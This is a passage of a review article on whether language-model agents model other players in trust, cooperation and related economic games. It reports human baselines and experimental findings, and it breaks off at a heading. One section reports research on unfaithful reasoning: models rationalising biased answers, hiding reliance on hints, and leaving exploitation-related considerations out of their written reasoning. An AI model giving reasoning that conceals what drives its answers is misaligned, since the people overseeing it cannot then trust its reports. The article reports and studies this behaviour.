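# Can language model agents model how other players behave in trust games, cooperation games and ethical dilemmas?

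## What does modelling another player mean, and which games test it?

A large language model (LLM), the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can play a game if someone describes the rules in words and treats its written answer as a move. Since about 2023, researchers have used this method to have LLMs play the games that economists and psychologists use to study trust, fairness and cooperation in people. Some hope to use LLMs as cheap substitutes for human subjects. Others expect LLMs to negotiate and help make policy, and want to know how the models behave when the outcome depends on what someone else does.

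In this work, an LLM agent is a model given a role, a set of rules and a record of past events, and its text output counts as its move. A simulated participant is an agent that takes the place of a human subject. Modelling another player means having some representation of how that player decides and using it to predict the player's moves.

The literature often conflates modelling another player with two other abilities: choosing as a typical human would, and acting well on a prediction, which means choosing the move with the highest payoff if the prediction is right. An agent can have any one of these three abilities without the others, as the trust game shows.

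### The trust game

Joyce Berg, John Dickhaut and Kevin McCabe introduced the trust game in 1995. One player, the trustor, has $10 and decides how much of it to send to an anonymous partner, the trustee. The experimenter triples that amount. The trustee then decides how much to give back, and the game ends.

Suppose the trustor sends $6. The trustee gets $18 and returns $9. The trustor ends with 10 − 6 + 9 = $13 and the trustee with 18 − 9 = $9. Together they hold $22 where there had been $10, and the whole gain comes from the tripling. (In the 1995 experiment the trustee also started with $10, and would have finished this round with $19. Many later versions leave that out.)

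Suppose a trustor wants as much money as possible and expects the trustee to return a fraction *r* of the tripled money. Sending *N* dollars leaves the trustor with 10 − *N* + 3*rN*, or 10 + (3*r* − 1)*N*. The trustor should therefore send all ten dollars if *r* is above one third, because every dollar sent then earns a profit, and nothing if *r* is below one third. In game theory, a player's best response is the move that pays most given what they expect the other player to do.

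Now take a trustee who always returns half of what arrives, and three agents that each want to earn as much as they can:

- An agent sends $5 but forecasts that nothing will come back. Its choice is close to the human average. Its forecast is wrong, and an agent with that forecast should have kept its money.
- An agent forecasts, correctly, that half will come back, and sends nothing. It predicts well and makes no use of the prediction. Few people send nothing, so it does not resemble a typical human either.
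- An agent forecasts that nothing will come back, and sends nothing. That is the best response to its forecast, but the forecast is wrong and the choice is unusual for a human.

The agent that sent $5 finishes with $12.50, and the other two finish with the $10 they started with. An agent that both forecast correctly and chose the best response to its forecast would have finished with $15. The agent that made the human-like choice therefore earns more than the one that made the accurate forecast, so earnings alone are a poor guide to which ability an agent has.

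### What self-interest predicts, and what people do

If both players care only about their own money, and each knows this of the other, no money should move. The trustee decides last, and a trustee holding $18 loses a dollar for every dollar returned. Generosity can't be rewarded later, because there is no later round and nobody knows who the trustee is, so the trustee keeps everything. The trustor can work this out in advance, so *r* is zero and the best response is to send nothing. The trustor keeps the original $10, and the players forgo the $30 they could have had between them.

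This outcome is a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Croson and Buchan (1999), in *Gender and Culture*, describe it as the only equilibrium in which each player's plan also makes sense at every point the game could reach.

People do not play this way. In the 1995 experiment, 30 of 32 trustors sent something, Croson and Buchan report. They sent $5.16 on average and got $4.66 back, so the average trustor lost fifty cents. Individual behaviour varied widely. According to EconPort's summary of the experiment, *Trust, reciprocity, and social history*, five trustors sent the full $10. Of the 28 trustees whose partners had sent more than a dollar, twelve gave back a dollar or less and another twelve gave back more than their partner had sent. Whether a trustor gains by sending money depends heavily on the trustee, and in a single anonymous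 round the trustor has no way to find out what the trustee is like.

Many groups have since repeated the experiment. Johnson and Mislin (2011), in *Trust games*, pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. Their averages are the usual human baseline. Trustors send 50% of their money, and trustees return 37% of what they could return. With tripling, a return of one third repays the trustor, so 37% gives a profit of about 11 cents per dollar sent. Results vary widely between studies. An earlier version of their analysis, *Cultures of Kindness*, includes one study in which trustors sent 31% and another in which they sent 76%. Johnson and Mislin also found that people send significantly different amounts when the counterpart is simulated, which makes it harder to compare human figures with games played among machines.

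*The determinants of trust* (Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues, 2024) provides a newer baseline from representative samples totalling 7,236 people in six rich countries. Trustors sent 60% of their endowment on average. Two fifths sent exactly half, and 5% sent nothing. Trustees returned 34% of everything they held, including the 10 units they were given at the start in this version.

In the same data, how much people sent was only loosely related to what they expected back. Trustors expected to get back 9 units on average if they sent 5, and trustees who were sent 5 returned a little over 9, so as a group people predicted the average partner very well. Yet these expectations explained only about 6.6% of the variation in how much people sent, while the amount they gave away in a separate game with no possibility of return explained 12.5%. A good part of what looks like trust seems to be generosity,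 and an LLM that sends a human-like amount might likewise be reproducing generosity without predicting what the trustee will return.

### The other standard games

The separate game was the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the other must accept the division. A purely selfish dictator would give nothing, but the people Kovacs and colleagues tested gave 4.3 units out of 10. The game is a useful control because the recipient makes no decision for the dictator to predict. In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a version in which the experimenter triples the gift, so it differs from the trust game only in that the recipient cannot send money back. In the human experiment they use as a reference, people sent $6.0 in the trust game and $3.6 in this dictator game. The difference is a rough measure of how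 much more people send when they hope to be repaid.

In the ultimatum game, a proposer suggests how to split a sum, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. By the same backward argument, a selfish responder accepts any positive amount, so a selfish proposer offers the smallest one possible. A proposer facing real people has to guess which offers the responder would find insulting enough to refuse.

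In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect. For example, each might get 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect; if only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Defection is the best response to either move, so mutual defection is the equilibrium of a single round, although both players would prefer mutual cooperation. When the game is repeated and the players do not know which round will be the last, cooperating can earn more than defecting, depending on the opponent. Constant defection still earns the most against someone who always cooperates or who picks moves at random. But against tit-for-tat, a strategy that opens with cooperation and then copies the other player's previous move, a player who gives enough weight to future rounds does better by cooperating. An agent in the repeated game therefore has a reason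 to work out its opponent's strategy and a history of moves from which to infer it.

The public goods game extends the conflict to a group. Each of *N* players decides how many tokens to put into a common pot. The experimenter multiplies the pot by a factor *R*, larger than 1 but smaller than *N*, and shares it out equally. Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How Far Are We on the Decision-Making of LLMs?*, show that each contributed token changes the contributor's own total by *R*/*N* − 1, which is negative, so contributing nothing is the equilibrium. Kovacs and colleagues used groups of four, with 10 units per player and a factor of 1.6. A player ends with 16 units if everyone gives everything, 10 if nobody gives anything, and 22 if they keep everything while the other three give everything. In practice, 82% of people raised their own contribution as the others' rose, so their choice depended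 on their forecast of what the others would do.

### How a language model becomes a player

All of these games fit into a paragraph of text. In the trust game of Xie and colleagues, the researchers told the model that it was taking part in an experiment, that it was paired online with an unknown player, and that it would receive $10. They explained the tripling and the possible return, and then asked: "How much money would you give to the other player?" The number in the answer was the move. (Most of the models they tried, which dated from 2022 and 2023, did send money.)

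One model answering one question would give something like a single subject, so researchers often add a persona, a description of a person for the model to play, to get a varied population. Xie and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4 write 53 personas, each with a name, age, gender, address, job and background; one is a 28-year-old software engineer in New York whose parents are both teachers. They also set the sampling temperature to 1. Temperature controls how random the model's choice of each next word is. Near zero, the model gives almost the same answer every time, and its answers vary more as the temperature rises. The spread of answers in such an experiment therefore depends partly on the experimenter's choice of personas and temperature, so researchers should be careful about treating it as equivalent to human diversity.

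In repeated games the model also needs a memory of earlier rounds, usually a running record in the prompt. Studies differ in how much they include. Xie and colleagues reported only the previous round to each player. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) listed every round so far, with both moves and the model's own payoff. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (Das and Dube, 2026) ran thirty-round prisoner's dilemmas and showed the model the last ten rounds. A short record limits what any player could infer. If the model and a tit-for-tat opponent have both defected for ten rounds, a ten-round record looks exactly like one from a game against someone who always defects.

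The wording also determines what counts as playing well. Sobotka and colleagues told the model that all players want to maximise their points, so it is fair to mark the model down for missing the best response. Xie and colleagues' trust game prompt sets no such goal, so the natural comparison is with human choices. The same model could do well by one standard and badly by the other.

Textbooks and papers often describe the classic games with the same numbers, and LLMs learn from such text. A model can therefore give the textbook answer to the prisoner's dilemma without predicting what the other player will do, a problem that rarely arises with human subjects. Huang and colleagues warn that a test may have appeared in a model's training data, so they vary the parameters of their games.

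### Theory of mind, from stories to games

Psychologists use the term theory of mind, or mentalizing, for the broader ability to infer another agent's beliefs and intentions. In the classic test, the false-belief story, a character puts an object in one place and leaves, and someone else moves it. The subject has to say where the character will look for it on returning. To answer correctly, the subject must distinguish what the character believes from where the object actually is.

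*ToMBench* (2024), a collection of theory-of-mind tests, reports that two groups in 2023 found very high scores for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on false-belief tasks, which some took as a sign that theory of mind had emerged by itself. It also describes an objection named after Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was picking up cues from its questioner. A model that has read many false-belief stories may likewise answer from their surface pattern, and small changes to a story could alter its performance.

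Games avoid part of this problem. In *Beyond Successful Play*, Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) note that the evidence in a story is fixed, whereas in a repeated game each move changes both the payoff and what the player sees next, and the opponent may be adapting too. They also note that a good payoff does not prove mentalizing, since a model can profit just by noticing that an opponent favours one move. They therefore divide play into steps. The player uses the history of the game to make an action forecast, which is a stated probability that the opponent will make a given move. The forecast implies a best response, the player makes an actual move, and the two players' moves together determine the payoff. When the opponent is a computer program with known rules, researchers can check the forecast against the opponent's true probabilities. They can separately check a belief report, which is the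 model's statement of what the opponent itself expects.

Weisz and Campbell (2024), in *Position*, similarly distinguish literal theory of mind, predicting what others do, from functional theory of mind, adapting to them sensibly. They found that many open models predict well but adapt poorly, even with very simple partners. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the knowing-doing gap.

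A model can play well without identifying its opponent, and it can also play worse than its information about the opponent would allow. Das and Dube had a reasoning model, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, play against an opponent that chose at random. The model named the opponent's type correctly only 26% of the time, yet it gave the best move an average probability of 0.87. It tended to defect when unsure, which is the best move against a random opponent. Sobotka and colleagues found the second pattern in Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and gpt-oss. They used simple statistical readouts of the models' internal activity to estimate hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy or cards, and calculated that acting optimally on those estimates would have improved payoffs in about 95% of games. These readouts show that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it to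 choose a move.

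## Do language models trust and repay trust as people do?

Language models trust and repay trust as people do only in part. As trustors, many models send amounts within the human range. But they respond less reliably than people to the chance of repayment, and they often fail to adjust to their partner over repeated rounds. Newer models don't come steadily closer to human behavior. Some models released in 2025 send almost nothing, and others send more than people do.

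Several later experiments reused the tasks or the research question of Xie and colleagues, who tested eleven models from 2022 and 2023: GPT-4, three versions of GPT-3.5, the older text-davinci-003, three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, and three sizes of Vicuna, an open model built on Llama. The prompt told the model to forget that it was an AI and to answer as one of the 53 personas. The model also had to write out its beliefs, desires and intentions before naming an amount. Whether such written reasons explain the choice is a separate question.

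People in the human reference data sent $5.97 on average. Most GPT-4 personas and most personas of the smallest Vicuna model sent more, while most personas of one GPT-3.5 version sent less. The smallest Llama 2 model often named an amount outside the $0 to $10 it could send.

Sending a sum near the human average is weak evidence that a model trusts as people do. A program that picked a whole number from 0 to 10 at random would send $5 on average, which is also close to what people send. Xie and colleagues therefore tested whether a model's choices respond to the same factors as human choices and change over time in the same way, which they call behavioural alignment. They took three factors from research on people: expected repayment, risk, and a preference for depending on people over chance. For each factor, they compared two games meant to differ in little else.

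### Expected repayment

The first pair is the trust game and the tripled dictator game, in which the recipient can't return anything. People sent $2.40 more in the trust game ($6.0 against $3.6). GPT-4 also sent more in the trust game, but the difference was only $0.60 ($6.9 against $6.3), a quarter of the human difference. When repayment was impossible, people gave 60% as much as when it was possible, and GPT-4 gave 91% as much. Kovacs and colleagues' data already suggested that generosity accounts for a good part of human transfers in the trust game. It seems to account for nearly all of GPT-4's transfers.

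The estimate of a quarter is rough. Xie and colleagues report p-values of 0.01 for people and 0.05 for GPT-4 (a p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if repayment had no effect). Those values imply plausible ranges for the difference of about $0.40 to $4.40 for people and about zero to $1.30 for GPT-4. So it is uncertain whether GPT-4 responded to repayment at all, and whether it responded less than people do.

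The smaller models' results are harder to interpret. The appendix gives a p-value of 0.03 for text-davinci-003 and for the two larger Llama 2 models. But according to the main text, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 did not send more when repayment was possible, so it presumably sent less.

A similar comparison of more recent models also gave mixed results. In *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games*, Polachek, Romano and Tonguc (2026) had ten prominent LLMs divide money in both games. A proposer who thinks about the responder should offer more in the ultimatum game, where the responder can refuse, but only five of the ten models did.

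### Risk

For the second factor, the trustor chooses between a safe outcome, in which each player gets $10, and trusting the other player. If the trust pays off, both get $15. If it doesn't, the trustor gets $8 and the other player gets $22. The prompt states the probability *p* that trust will pay off. A risk-neutral player, meaning one who cares only about average earnings, is indifferent when

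15*p* + 8(1 − *p*) = 10

This gives 7*p* = 2, so *p* is about 0.29. Trusting earns more on average than the safe option only when the probability is above that. In one version of the game the other player decides whether to honour the trust, and in the other the outcome is random.

Xie and colleagues tested ten values of *p*, from 0.1 to 1.0, and recorded the share of personas that chose to trust. For GPT-4, text-davinci-003 and one version of GPT-3.5, the share generally rose with *p*. GPT-4's curve looked most like the human one. The share did not generally rise with *p* for the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna.

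I would put little weight on the shared upward slope, because the human curve could not have done anything but rise.

Iris Bohnet and Richard Zeckhauser, whose 2004 experiment supplied the human data, asked each participant for the lowest probability at which they would trust. Someone who would trust at 0.4 therefore counts as trusting at 0.5 as well, so the human curve has to rise. A model answers ten separate questions, and its curve doesn't have to rise, so a rising curve does show some sensitivity to risk. A better test of resemblance is where the curve climbs relative to 0.29, the probability at which the trustor breaks even on average. Generosity complicates this test too, because trusting at a probability of 0.1 costs the trustor $1.30 on average but brings the other player an extra $11.30, so a generous player might well trust anyway.

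The wording is also a problem, because the prompt for the version where chance decides still ends with the question of whether the model would "trust the other player", who has no decision to make.

### People and chance

The third pair of games tests whether players would rather depend on a person than on a gamble with the same odds. In both games, the player chooses between a certain $5 and a risky option that pays $10 with a 46% chance and otherwise nothing. The 46% is the chance that another player will honour the trust in one game, and the chance of winning a bet in the other. The risky option is worth $4.60 on average, so a risk-neutral, selfish player would take the $5.

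Among people, 54% relied on the other player and 29% took the gamble, compared with 72% and 21% for GPT-4. GPT-4 therefore favored relying on a person by 51 percentage points, about twice the human margin of 25 points. Most of the other models also favored relying on the other player, but the 13-billion-parameter Vicuna again did not.

However, the two prompts also differ in whether anyone else can earn money. In the game with another player, taking the safe $5 leaves that player with nothing, while trusting gives them $10 or $20. In the gamble, nobody else earns anything. A model with a strong tendency to give money away would therefore trust the person and decline the gamble, even if it had no preference for people over chance. This explanation is plausible for GPT-4, which gave away large amounts in the dictator game.

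### Play over several rounds

Xie and colleagues also ran a repeated trust game of seven rounds, with 16 pairs of GPT-4 personas and 16 of GPT-3.5 personas. They compared these pairs with 16 human groups from a 2004 experiment and identified three common patterns in the human play.

| Pattern | GPT-4 pairs | GPT-3.5 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The trustee usually returns more than the trustor sent | 14 of 16 | 10 of 16 |
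| The share returned stays within 10% from one round to the next, except in the last round | 14 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| The amounts do not swing up and down often | 16 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

GPT-4 does much better than GPT-3.5 on these patterns, but they mostly measure steadiness. A trustor that sent $5 every round and a trustee that returned $7.50 every round would satisfy all three, even if neither paid any attention to the other. The stable-share pattern also leaves out the last round, when a human trustee is most tempted to keep everything because there is no more trust to earn. The models could not have reacted to that temptation, since their prompts did not say how many rounds there would be.

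Some GPT-4 pairs seemed to build on earlier rounds. In one pair, the trustor sent $7, got half of the tripled money back, and sent $8 in the next round. This could be adaptation or a habit of sending a little more each time. Distinguishing the two would require seeing what the same trustor does with a partner who returns nothing.

### What "high behavioural alignment" means

Xie and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 shows high behavioural alignment with people. Their evidence mostly supports the claim that when a factor changes, GPT-4's choices tend to move in the same direction as human choices. It gives much less support to the claim that they move by the same amount.

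A researcher who wants to know which of two rules would lead to more trust might need only the direction of the effect. Deciding whether a rule would increase trust enough to justify adopting it also requires the size, and a researcher who relied on GPT-4's figures would underestimate the effect of possible repayment by a factor of four and overestimate the preference for people over chance by a factor of two.

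GPT-4 also responded to details that don't affect the payoffs. It sent $0.55 more than usual when the prompt described the trustee as a woman and $0.21 less when it described the trustee as a man. This $0.76 difference is larger than the $0.60 that the possibility of repayment added. People may well have similar biases, but a simulation in which the partner's gender matters more than the partner's ability to repay is a questionable guide to why people trust.

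Xie and colleagues added either "You need to trust the other player" or "You must not trust the other player" to the persona. Only a few models, including GPT-4, followed both instructions. Most sent less when told not to trust, with text-davinci-003 sending $1.26 less. The researchers infer that trust in these models is easier to undermine than to increase. Part of this asymmetry may come from the $10 limit, at least for GPT-4, which already sent $6.9 and could lower that amount by more than it could raise it. Asking GPT-4 to think step by step changed the amount it sent by only two cents.

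*Propensity to trust in Large Language Models* points out that economic trust games reduce trust to a small set of numerical choices under fixed payoff rules. A model that matched people exactly in these games might still differ from them when deciding whether to believe a colleague's report or share a secret.

### Repayment and adaptation

Ou, Eikmans and colleagues (2025) found larger differences on the trustee's side of the game, which received less attention from Xie and colleagues. They tested ChatGPT-4, Claude and Google's Bard in three variants of the trust game, covering both single-round and repeated play. Each model played under a neutral, a selfish and an unselfish persona. Google renamed Bard as Gemini in February 2024, so the results describe older systems, from about the same period as GPT-4.

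The models' opening transfers resembled those of human players, but their repayments did not. Over several rounds, the models hardly adapted in any consistent way to what their partner had done. The persona, which is the experimenter's description of the player, affected play more than the choice of model or game did, so much of what such an experiment measures is the effect of that description.

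Hang, Ling and Liu reached a similar result in 2026 with a much longer game of 50 rounds, played by 100 people and three models, ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. The people adjusted their trust to how trustworthy the partner was, and reacted about equally strongly to unexpected gains and unexpected violations. Each model had its own way of playing and changed it little or not at all in response to the history. A lack of information probably doesn't explain why the models adapted so little, because 50 rounds give a player plenty of evidence about a partner.

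Other models do adapt, at least under some instructions. Li, Sedoc and Sundararajan (2025), in *Reasoning and the Trusting Behavior of DeepSeek and GPT*, had models play ten rounds as the trustor against a program that returned a fixed share of the tripled money (none, half or all). The prompt included the number of rounds remaining, the average amount the partner had returned, and a goal, which was to be helpful, to maximise profit or to seek risk.

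Li and colleagues report each model's earnings as a share of the most it could have earned against that partner. Because the program follows a fixed rule, we can estimate the average amount sent from these earnings. For instance, if the partner returns half, every dollar sent earns a profit of 50 cents. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one trained to write out its thinking at length before it answers), made 90% of the possible $150 when told to maximise profit. That is $135, which is $35 more than it would have had by keeping everything, so it must have sent about $70 over the ten rounds. The other approximate figures below come from the same calculation.

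| Model | Goal | Sent per round if the partner returns nothing | Half | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | Maximise profit | $0.70 | $7.00 | $6.30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Be helpful | $0.80 | $9.10 | $8.50 |
| o1-mini | Maximise profit | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| o1-mini | Be helpful | $0.40 | $6.70 | $6.90 |
| o3-mini | Maximise profit | $0 | $0 | $1.00 |
| o3-mini | Be helpful | $0.80 | $9.40 | $9.40 |
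| o3-mini | Seek risk | $10 | $10 | $10 |

When told to maximise profit, OpenAI's o1-mini and o3-mini sent almost nothing, even to a partner who would have returned three dollars for every dollar. This is the textbook equilibrium for selfish players, and it is self-confirming because a trustor who never sends anything never learns what the partner would have returned. DeepSeek-R1 sent money early on to test the partner and then adjusted.

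Li and colleagues interpret this as a failure by the OpenAI models to think ahead, but the results for the helpful goal suggest a narrower explanation. With that goal, o3-mini sent less than a dollar per round to the partner who returned nothing and more than nine dollars to the other two, so it could evidently use the partner's record. The instruction to maximise profit seems to have led it to apply the textbook solution before it had any record to use.

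These results are hard to reconcile with those of Hang and colleagues, particularly as GPT-4o-mini, which is not a reasoning model, also sent much more to the trustworthy partners in Li and colleagues' experiment. One possible reason is that the prompt gave the models the average of the partner's returns, so they did not have to infer it from a long list of rounds. The program was also perfectly consistent, which human partners rarely are. The experiment had no human players, so it can show that a model adapts to its partner but not that it adapts as much or as fast as a person would.

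### Do newer models come closer to people?

There is no steady trend in that direction. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, three of which were trust games. Their scores on an index of trust ranged from 0.03 for OpenAI's GPT-5 Nano to 0.66 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, both released in 2025. People typically send about half their money, so the human baseline of about 0.5 falls within this wide range. A model's developer explained more of the variation in trust than its size, reasoning ability or generation did, which Affonso attributes to differences in training.

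The exact scores are tentative because Affonso ran the nine most advanced models, including Claude Opus 4.5, only once in each combination of game and opponent. Those models also faced only programmed strategies, while GPT-5 Nano and the other cheaper models played against one another as well. Some of the gap in trust could therefore reflect the difference in opponents, though this seems unlikely to explain a range from 0.03 to 0.66.

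Training can also have unexpected effects on how much a model sends. *Social Priors* (2026), which reuses the trust game of Xie and colleagues, compares a model with two versions trained further, one to be prosocial and the other antisocial. When the models had no record of the other player's behaviour, both trained versions sent more than the original, even though the antisocial version had lower trust scores on a questionnaire.

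A model might still have an accurate idea of how much people repay, even if it does not send what people send. Yan, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games*, tested this with 20 models between November 2025 and January 2026. They wanted each model's prior, meaning the repayment it expects before it has seen much evidence. Their method works as follows:

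1. The model sees five past exchanges, in which trustors sent $1, $3, $5, $7 and $9, and predicts what fraction of the money a new trustee will return.
2. A program uses that prediction to generate five new exchanges. If the model predicted 40%, for example, each dollar that a trustee receives has a 40% chance of going back.
3. The model sees only the new exchanges and predicts again, and the cycle repeats 30 times.

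Because the model gets so little evidence at each step, the influence of the starting exchanges fades. If the model combines evidence with its prior as probability theory prescribes, its predictions eventually follow the prior. Yan and colleagues ran the process 30 times from each of nine starting values, and the predictions usually settled within 20 steps.

They compared the models' predictions with human repayment in Johnson and Mislin's data, which averages 37%. GPT-4.1 came closest to the human data. Both Grok-4.1-Fast and GPT-5.2, which is newer than GPT-4.1, expected less repayment than people give. The predictions of Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B clustered around two values. A model's score on LMArena, which ranks models by people's votes between their answers, was not significantly related to how closely it matched people. General improvement, as measured by LMArena, does not seem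 to bring more human-like expectations.

The human benchmark's standard deviation of 0.114 appears to measure variation between the averages of different experiments, and individual trustees vary far more. A model that closely matched the benchmark would predict the average result of a trust experiment well but might still underestimate how often individual trustees keep everything.

Yan and colleagues also tested whether the priors predict a model's own behavior. They had GPT-4.1 play the trustee after seeing one earlier exchange. Predictions based on its own prior had a correlation of 0.82 with the amounts it returned, compared with 0.79 for predictions that assumed every repayment rate was equally likely. Most of the predictive power therefore came from the exchange GPT-4.1 had seen.

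A simulated population should vary as people do, as well as match the human average. The literature review in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) finds that models tend to look human in aggregate but become more deterministic as they grow more capable. If that holds for trust games, more capable models could be worse at simulating a population of participants.

Researchers can restore much of the variety through the prompt. Jackson, Manning and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior with Type Vectors Using AI*, gave a model numerical traits, such as "Altruism: 2 out of 5, Risk Aversion: 4 out of 5", and searched for the settings that best reproduced human choices. Their data covered 119,147 decisions by 78,657 people in ten game roles, including both roles in the trust game. Three traits (risk aversion, strategic sophistication and trust) were enough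 to closely match the distribution of human choices. The researchers also fitted traits to each person's play in some games, then used those traits to predict the person's choices in a game left out of the fitting. The predictions worked well for almost all subjects.

This is the closest match to human trust-game play among these studies, and it came from fitting the prompts to human data. It shows that a model can produce the range of choices people make once someone has found the right settings, but not that it does so by default. Jackson and colleagues caution that a good fit does not establish that the model captures people's motivations and reasoning.

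## Do their stated beliefs explain their choices?

Language models' stated beliefs only loosely predict what they do in trust games. Models usually write a sensible reason for the amount they send. But when the same models play personas, their giving often contradicts their stated beliefs about who gives more. Researchers can also change how much a model gives by altering its internal activity, with no written reason involved.

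The agents in Xie and colleagues' study wrote their reasons in the belief-desire-intention format, which programmers of software agents were using in the 1990s. A belief is what the agent takes to be true, a desire is what it wants, and an intention is what it has decided to do. One GPT-4 persona wrote of its "strong belief in the goodness of humanity" and sent $10. Another, an analyst, noted that it knew nothing about the other player, and sent $5.

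Xie and colleagues reasoned that sending a positive amount doesn't establish trust, because a model might be choosing sums at random. If the amount makes sense in light of the model's written reasons, however, they took this as evidence that the choice is not random and that the model has some degree of rationality.

### Why a fitting reason may not be the cause

This inference is weaker than it looks, because the model writes the amount after the reasons. A language model generates each word based on the words before it, so a high amount is more likely after a paragraph about human goodness than after a cautious one. Whether the model began with a trusting or a cautious sentence could have been random. The amount would then fit the reasons but still be largely due to chance.

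The model may also have settled on its answer before it starts to write, which *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) calls post-hoc reasoning. Or the answer may depend on something the text leaves out. GPT-4 sent more to women than to men, for instance, and an explanation about goodwill would fit either amount without mentioning gender. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites experiments in which models rationalised answers that a biased prompt had pushed them towards. It also cites an experiment in which reasoning models that relied on a hint disclosed this less than 20% of the time.

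Written reasoning can still affect the choice. In a study with Das and Dube, Chaipat Tirapongprasert interrupted DeepSeek-R1 after every sentence of its reasoning in the prisoner's dilemma and asked what kind of opponent it faced and which move it would make. Its view of the opponent typically settled between 29% (against constant defection) and 88% (against tit-for-tat) of the way through the text. Its choice of move settled only at about 98%, so the model had not simply picked a move and then justified it.

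The reasoning also raised the probability of the best move from 0.27 to 0.83 against an opponent that always cooperates, but lowered it from 0.71 to 0.35 against tit-for-tat.

Even here, the written reasoning was incomplete. In 74% of rounds, words about exploitation appeared in a readout of the model's internal activity but never in its written reasoning. That figure probably overstates how much the reasoning left out, because the readout lists 20 candidate words at every position in a long text and a single appearance was enough to count. A reasoning model that writes at length may also differ a lot from GPT-4 writing a few sentences about its beliefs and desires.

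### Do personas behave as the model says they will?

A harder test is to collect the stated belief separately from the choice, so that the model can't simply continue its own text. Mannekote, Davies and colleagues (2025) did this in *Do Role-Playing Agents Practice What They Preach?* with Llama 3.1 (8 billion and 70 billion parameters) and Google's Gemma 2 (27 billion), all released in 2024. They asked each model how a trait such as age or education affects trust. They then had it play 50 personas as trustors and checked which groups sent more.

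The researchers asked for the belief in three ways. The model either ranked the groups by how trusting they are, did the same after reading the rules of the trust game, or estimated how many dollars each group would send. They scored the answers with a rank correlation, which is 1 if the stated order matches the order of the actual transfers and −1 if it is exactly reversed. The median correlation over nine traits ranged from 0.00 to 0.83, depending on the model and the question. Explaining the game first did not help, and for Gemma it lowered the median from 0.80 to 0.40.

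Stated beliefs matched behavior much better for some traits than for others. Personas with higher openness to experience sent more, exactly as all three models had predicted. For education, every correlation between belief and behavior was negative, from −0.10 to −0.60. For age, the 70-billion-parameter Llama's correlation was −1.00 when it ranked groups without seeing the rules and 1.00 when it estimated dollars. The stated belief probably reversed, rather than the transfers, because the researchers set the temperature close to zero. This makes it hard to say what the model believed about age.

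These correlations are noisy. Citizenship has only two groups, so a random ordering would score perfectly half the time. With fifty personas, each of the four age groups has only about a dozen, so if age hardly affects the transfers, the order of the groups is mostly chance. A low score on a trait with little effect is therefore poor evidence of inconsistency.

The second measure avoids part of this problem. It compares the share of the variation in transfers that the model predicts a trait will explain with the share the trait does explain. In one sample answer, a model predicted that extremely liberal people would send $6.50 on average and extremely conservative people $3.50, with the groups between them sending intermediate amounts. Given the spread it predicted within each group, political views would account for 23% of the variation.

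Models that estimated dollars generally exaggerated such effects. For openness, all three missed the actual share by about 55 percentage points. One plausible explanation is that a question about a single trait prompts a stereotyped answer, whereas each of a persona's many traits has less influence on the amount.

The prompt for these personas also asked for a belief, a desire and an intention, the format Xie and colleagues used to argue that agents choose rationally. Personas can therefore give reasons in this format while their transfers contradict the model's general beliefs about who sends more. This doesn't make any single persona inconsistent, since a person can have good reasons for a gift and be wrong about how age affects giving. But a researcher can't assume from a few personas' reasons that the simulated population will follow the model's stated views.

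### Imposing a belief

If a model's beliefs are wrong, a researcher might want to correct them in the prompt, for example by stating that older people are more generous. Mannekote and colleagues tested this by adding the model's own rankings, or altered versions of them, to the role-play prompt. The table shows how well the transfers matched each ranking. The first row had no ranking in the prompt, so its transfers are compared with the model's stated beliefs.

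| Ranking in the prompt | Gemma 2 27B | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| The model's own | 0.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Slightly altered | 0.08 | 0.30 | −0.14 |
| Heavily altered | 0.14 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

A model that followed the prompt would score close to 1 in the last three rows. The Llama models came close only when the prompt gave them their own rankings. The smaller Llama followed its own ranking perfectly but failed to follow a slightly altered one (correlation of 0.80 with the original). Gemma did worse even when the prompt repeated its own beliefs.

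The prompt may explain part of the failure. In Mannekote and colleagues' sample prompt, the family background categories appear only as numbers ("1s are more interpersonal trusting than 2s"), which a model may not have been able to connect to its persona. Still, researchers who state a belief in a prompt should check that the model's behaviour matches it before they rely on the simulation.

### Forecasting one's own moves

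Mannekote and colleagues also tested whether a model can predict what a single persona will do. The persona forecast its transfers over six rounds against a trustee who always returned up to $1, up to $3 or up to $5. The model then played the rounds, and the researchers averaged the absolute difference between the forecast and actual transfers. For most combinations of model and trustee, the error grew as the forecast reached further ahead. It stayed flat or fell slightly only for the smaller Llama against the two more generous trustees.

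A persona can forecast different choices from the same stated belief. One persona, a 25-year-old from Arkansas, faced the trustee who returns at most $1. It predicted that it would send $0, $3, $3 and $0 in the first four rounds, and each time it cited the same correct belief, that the trustee would return $1. In round three, it saw no reason for the trustee to change and so planned to send $3, which would lose it $2. In round four, it gave the same reason for planning to send nothing.

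A difference between the prompts may also explain the forecasting errors. The forecasting prompt described the trustee's rule, while the playing prompt seems to have given only the history of earlier rounds, so the model may have forecast with information it lacked when it played.

### Do stronger models do better?

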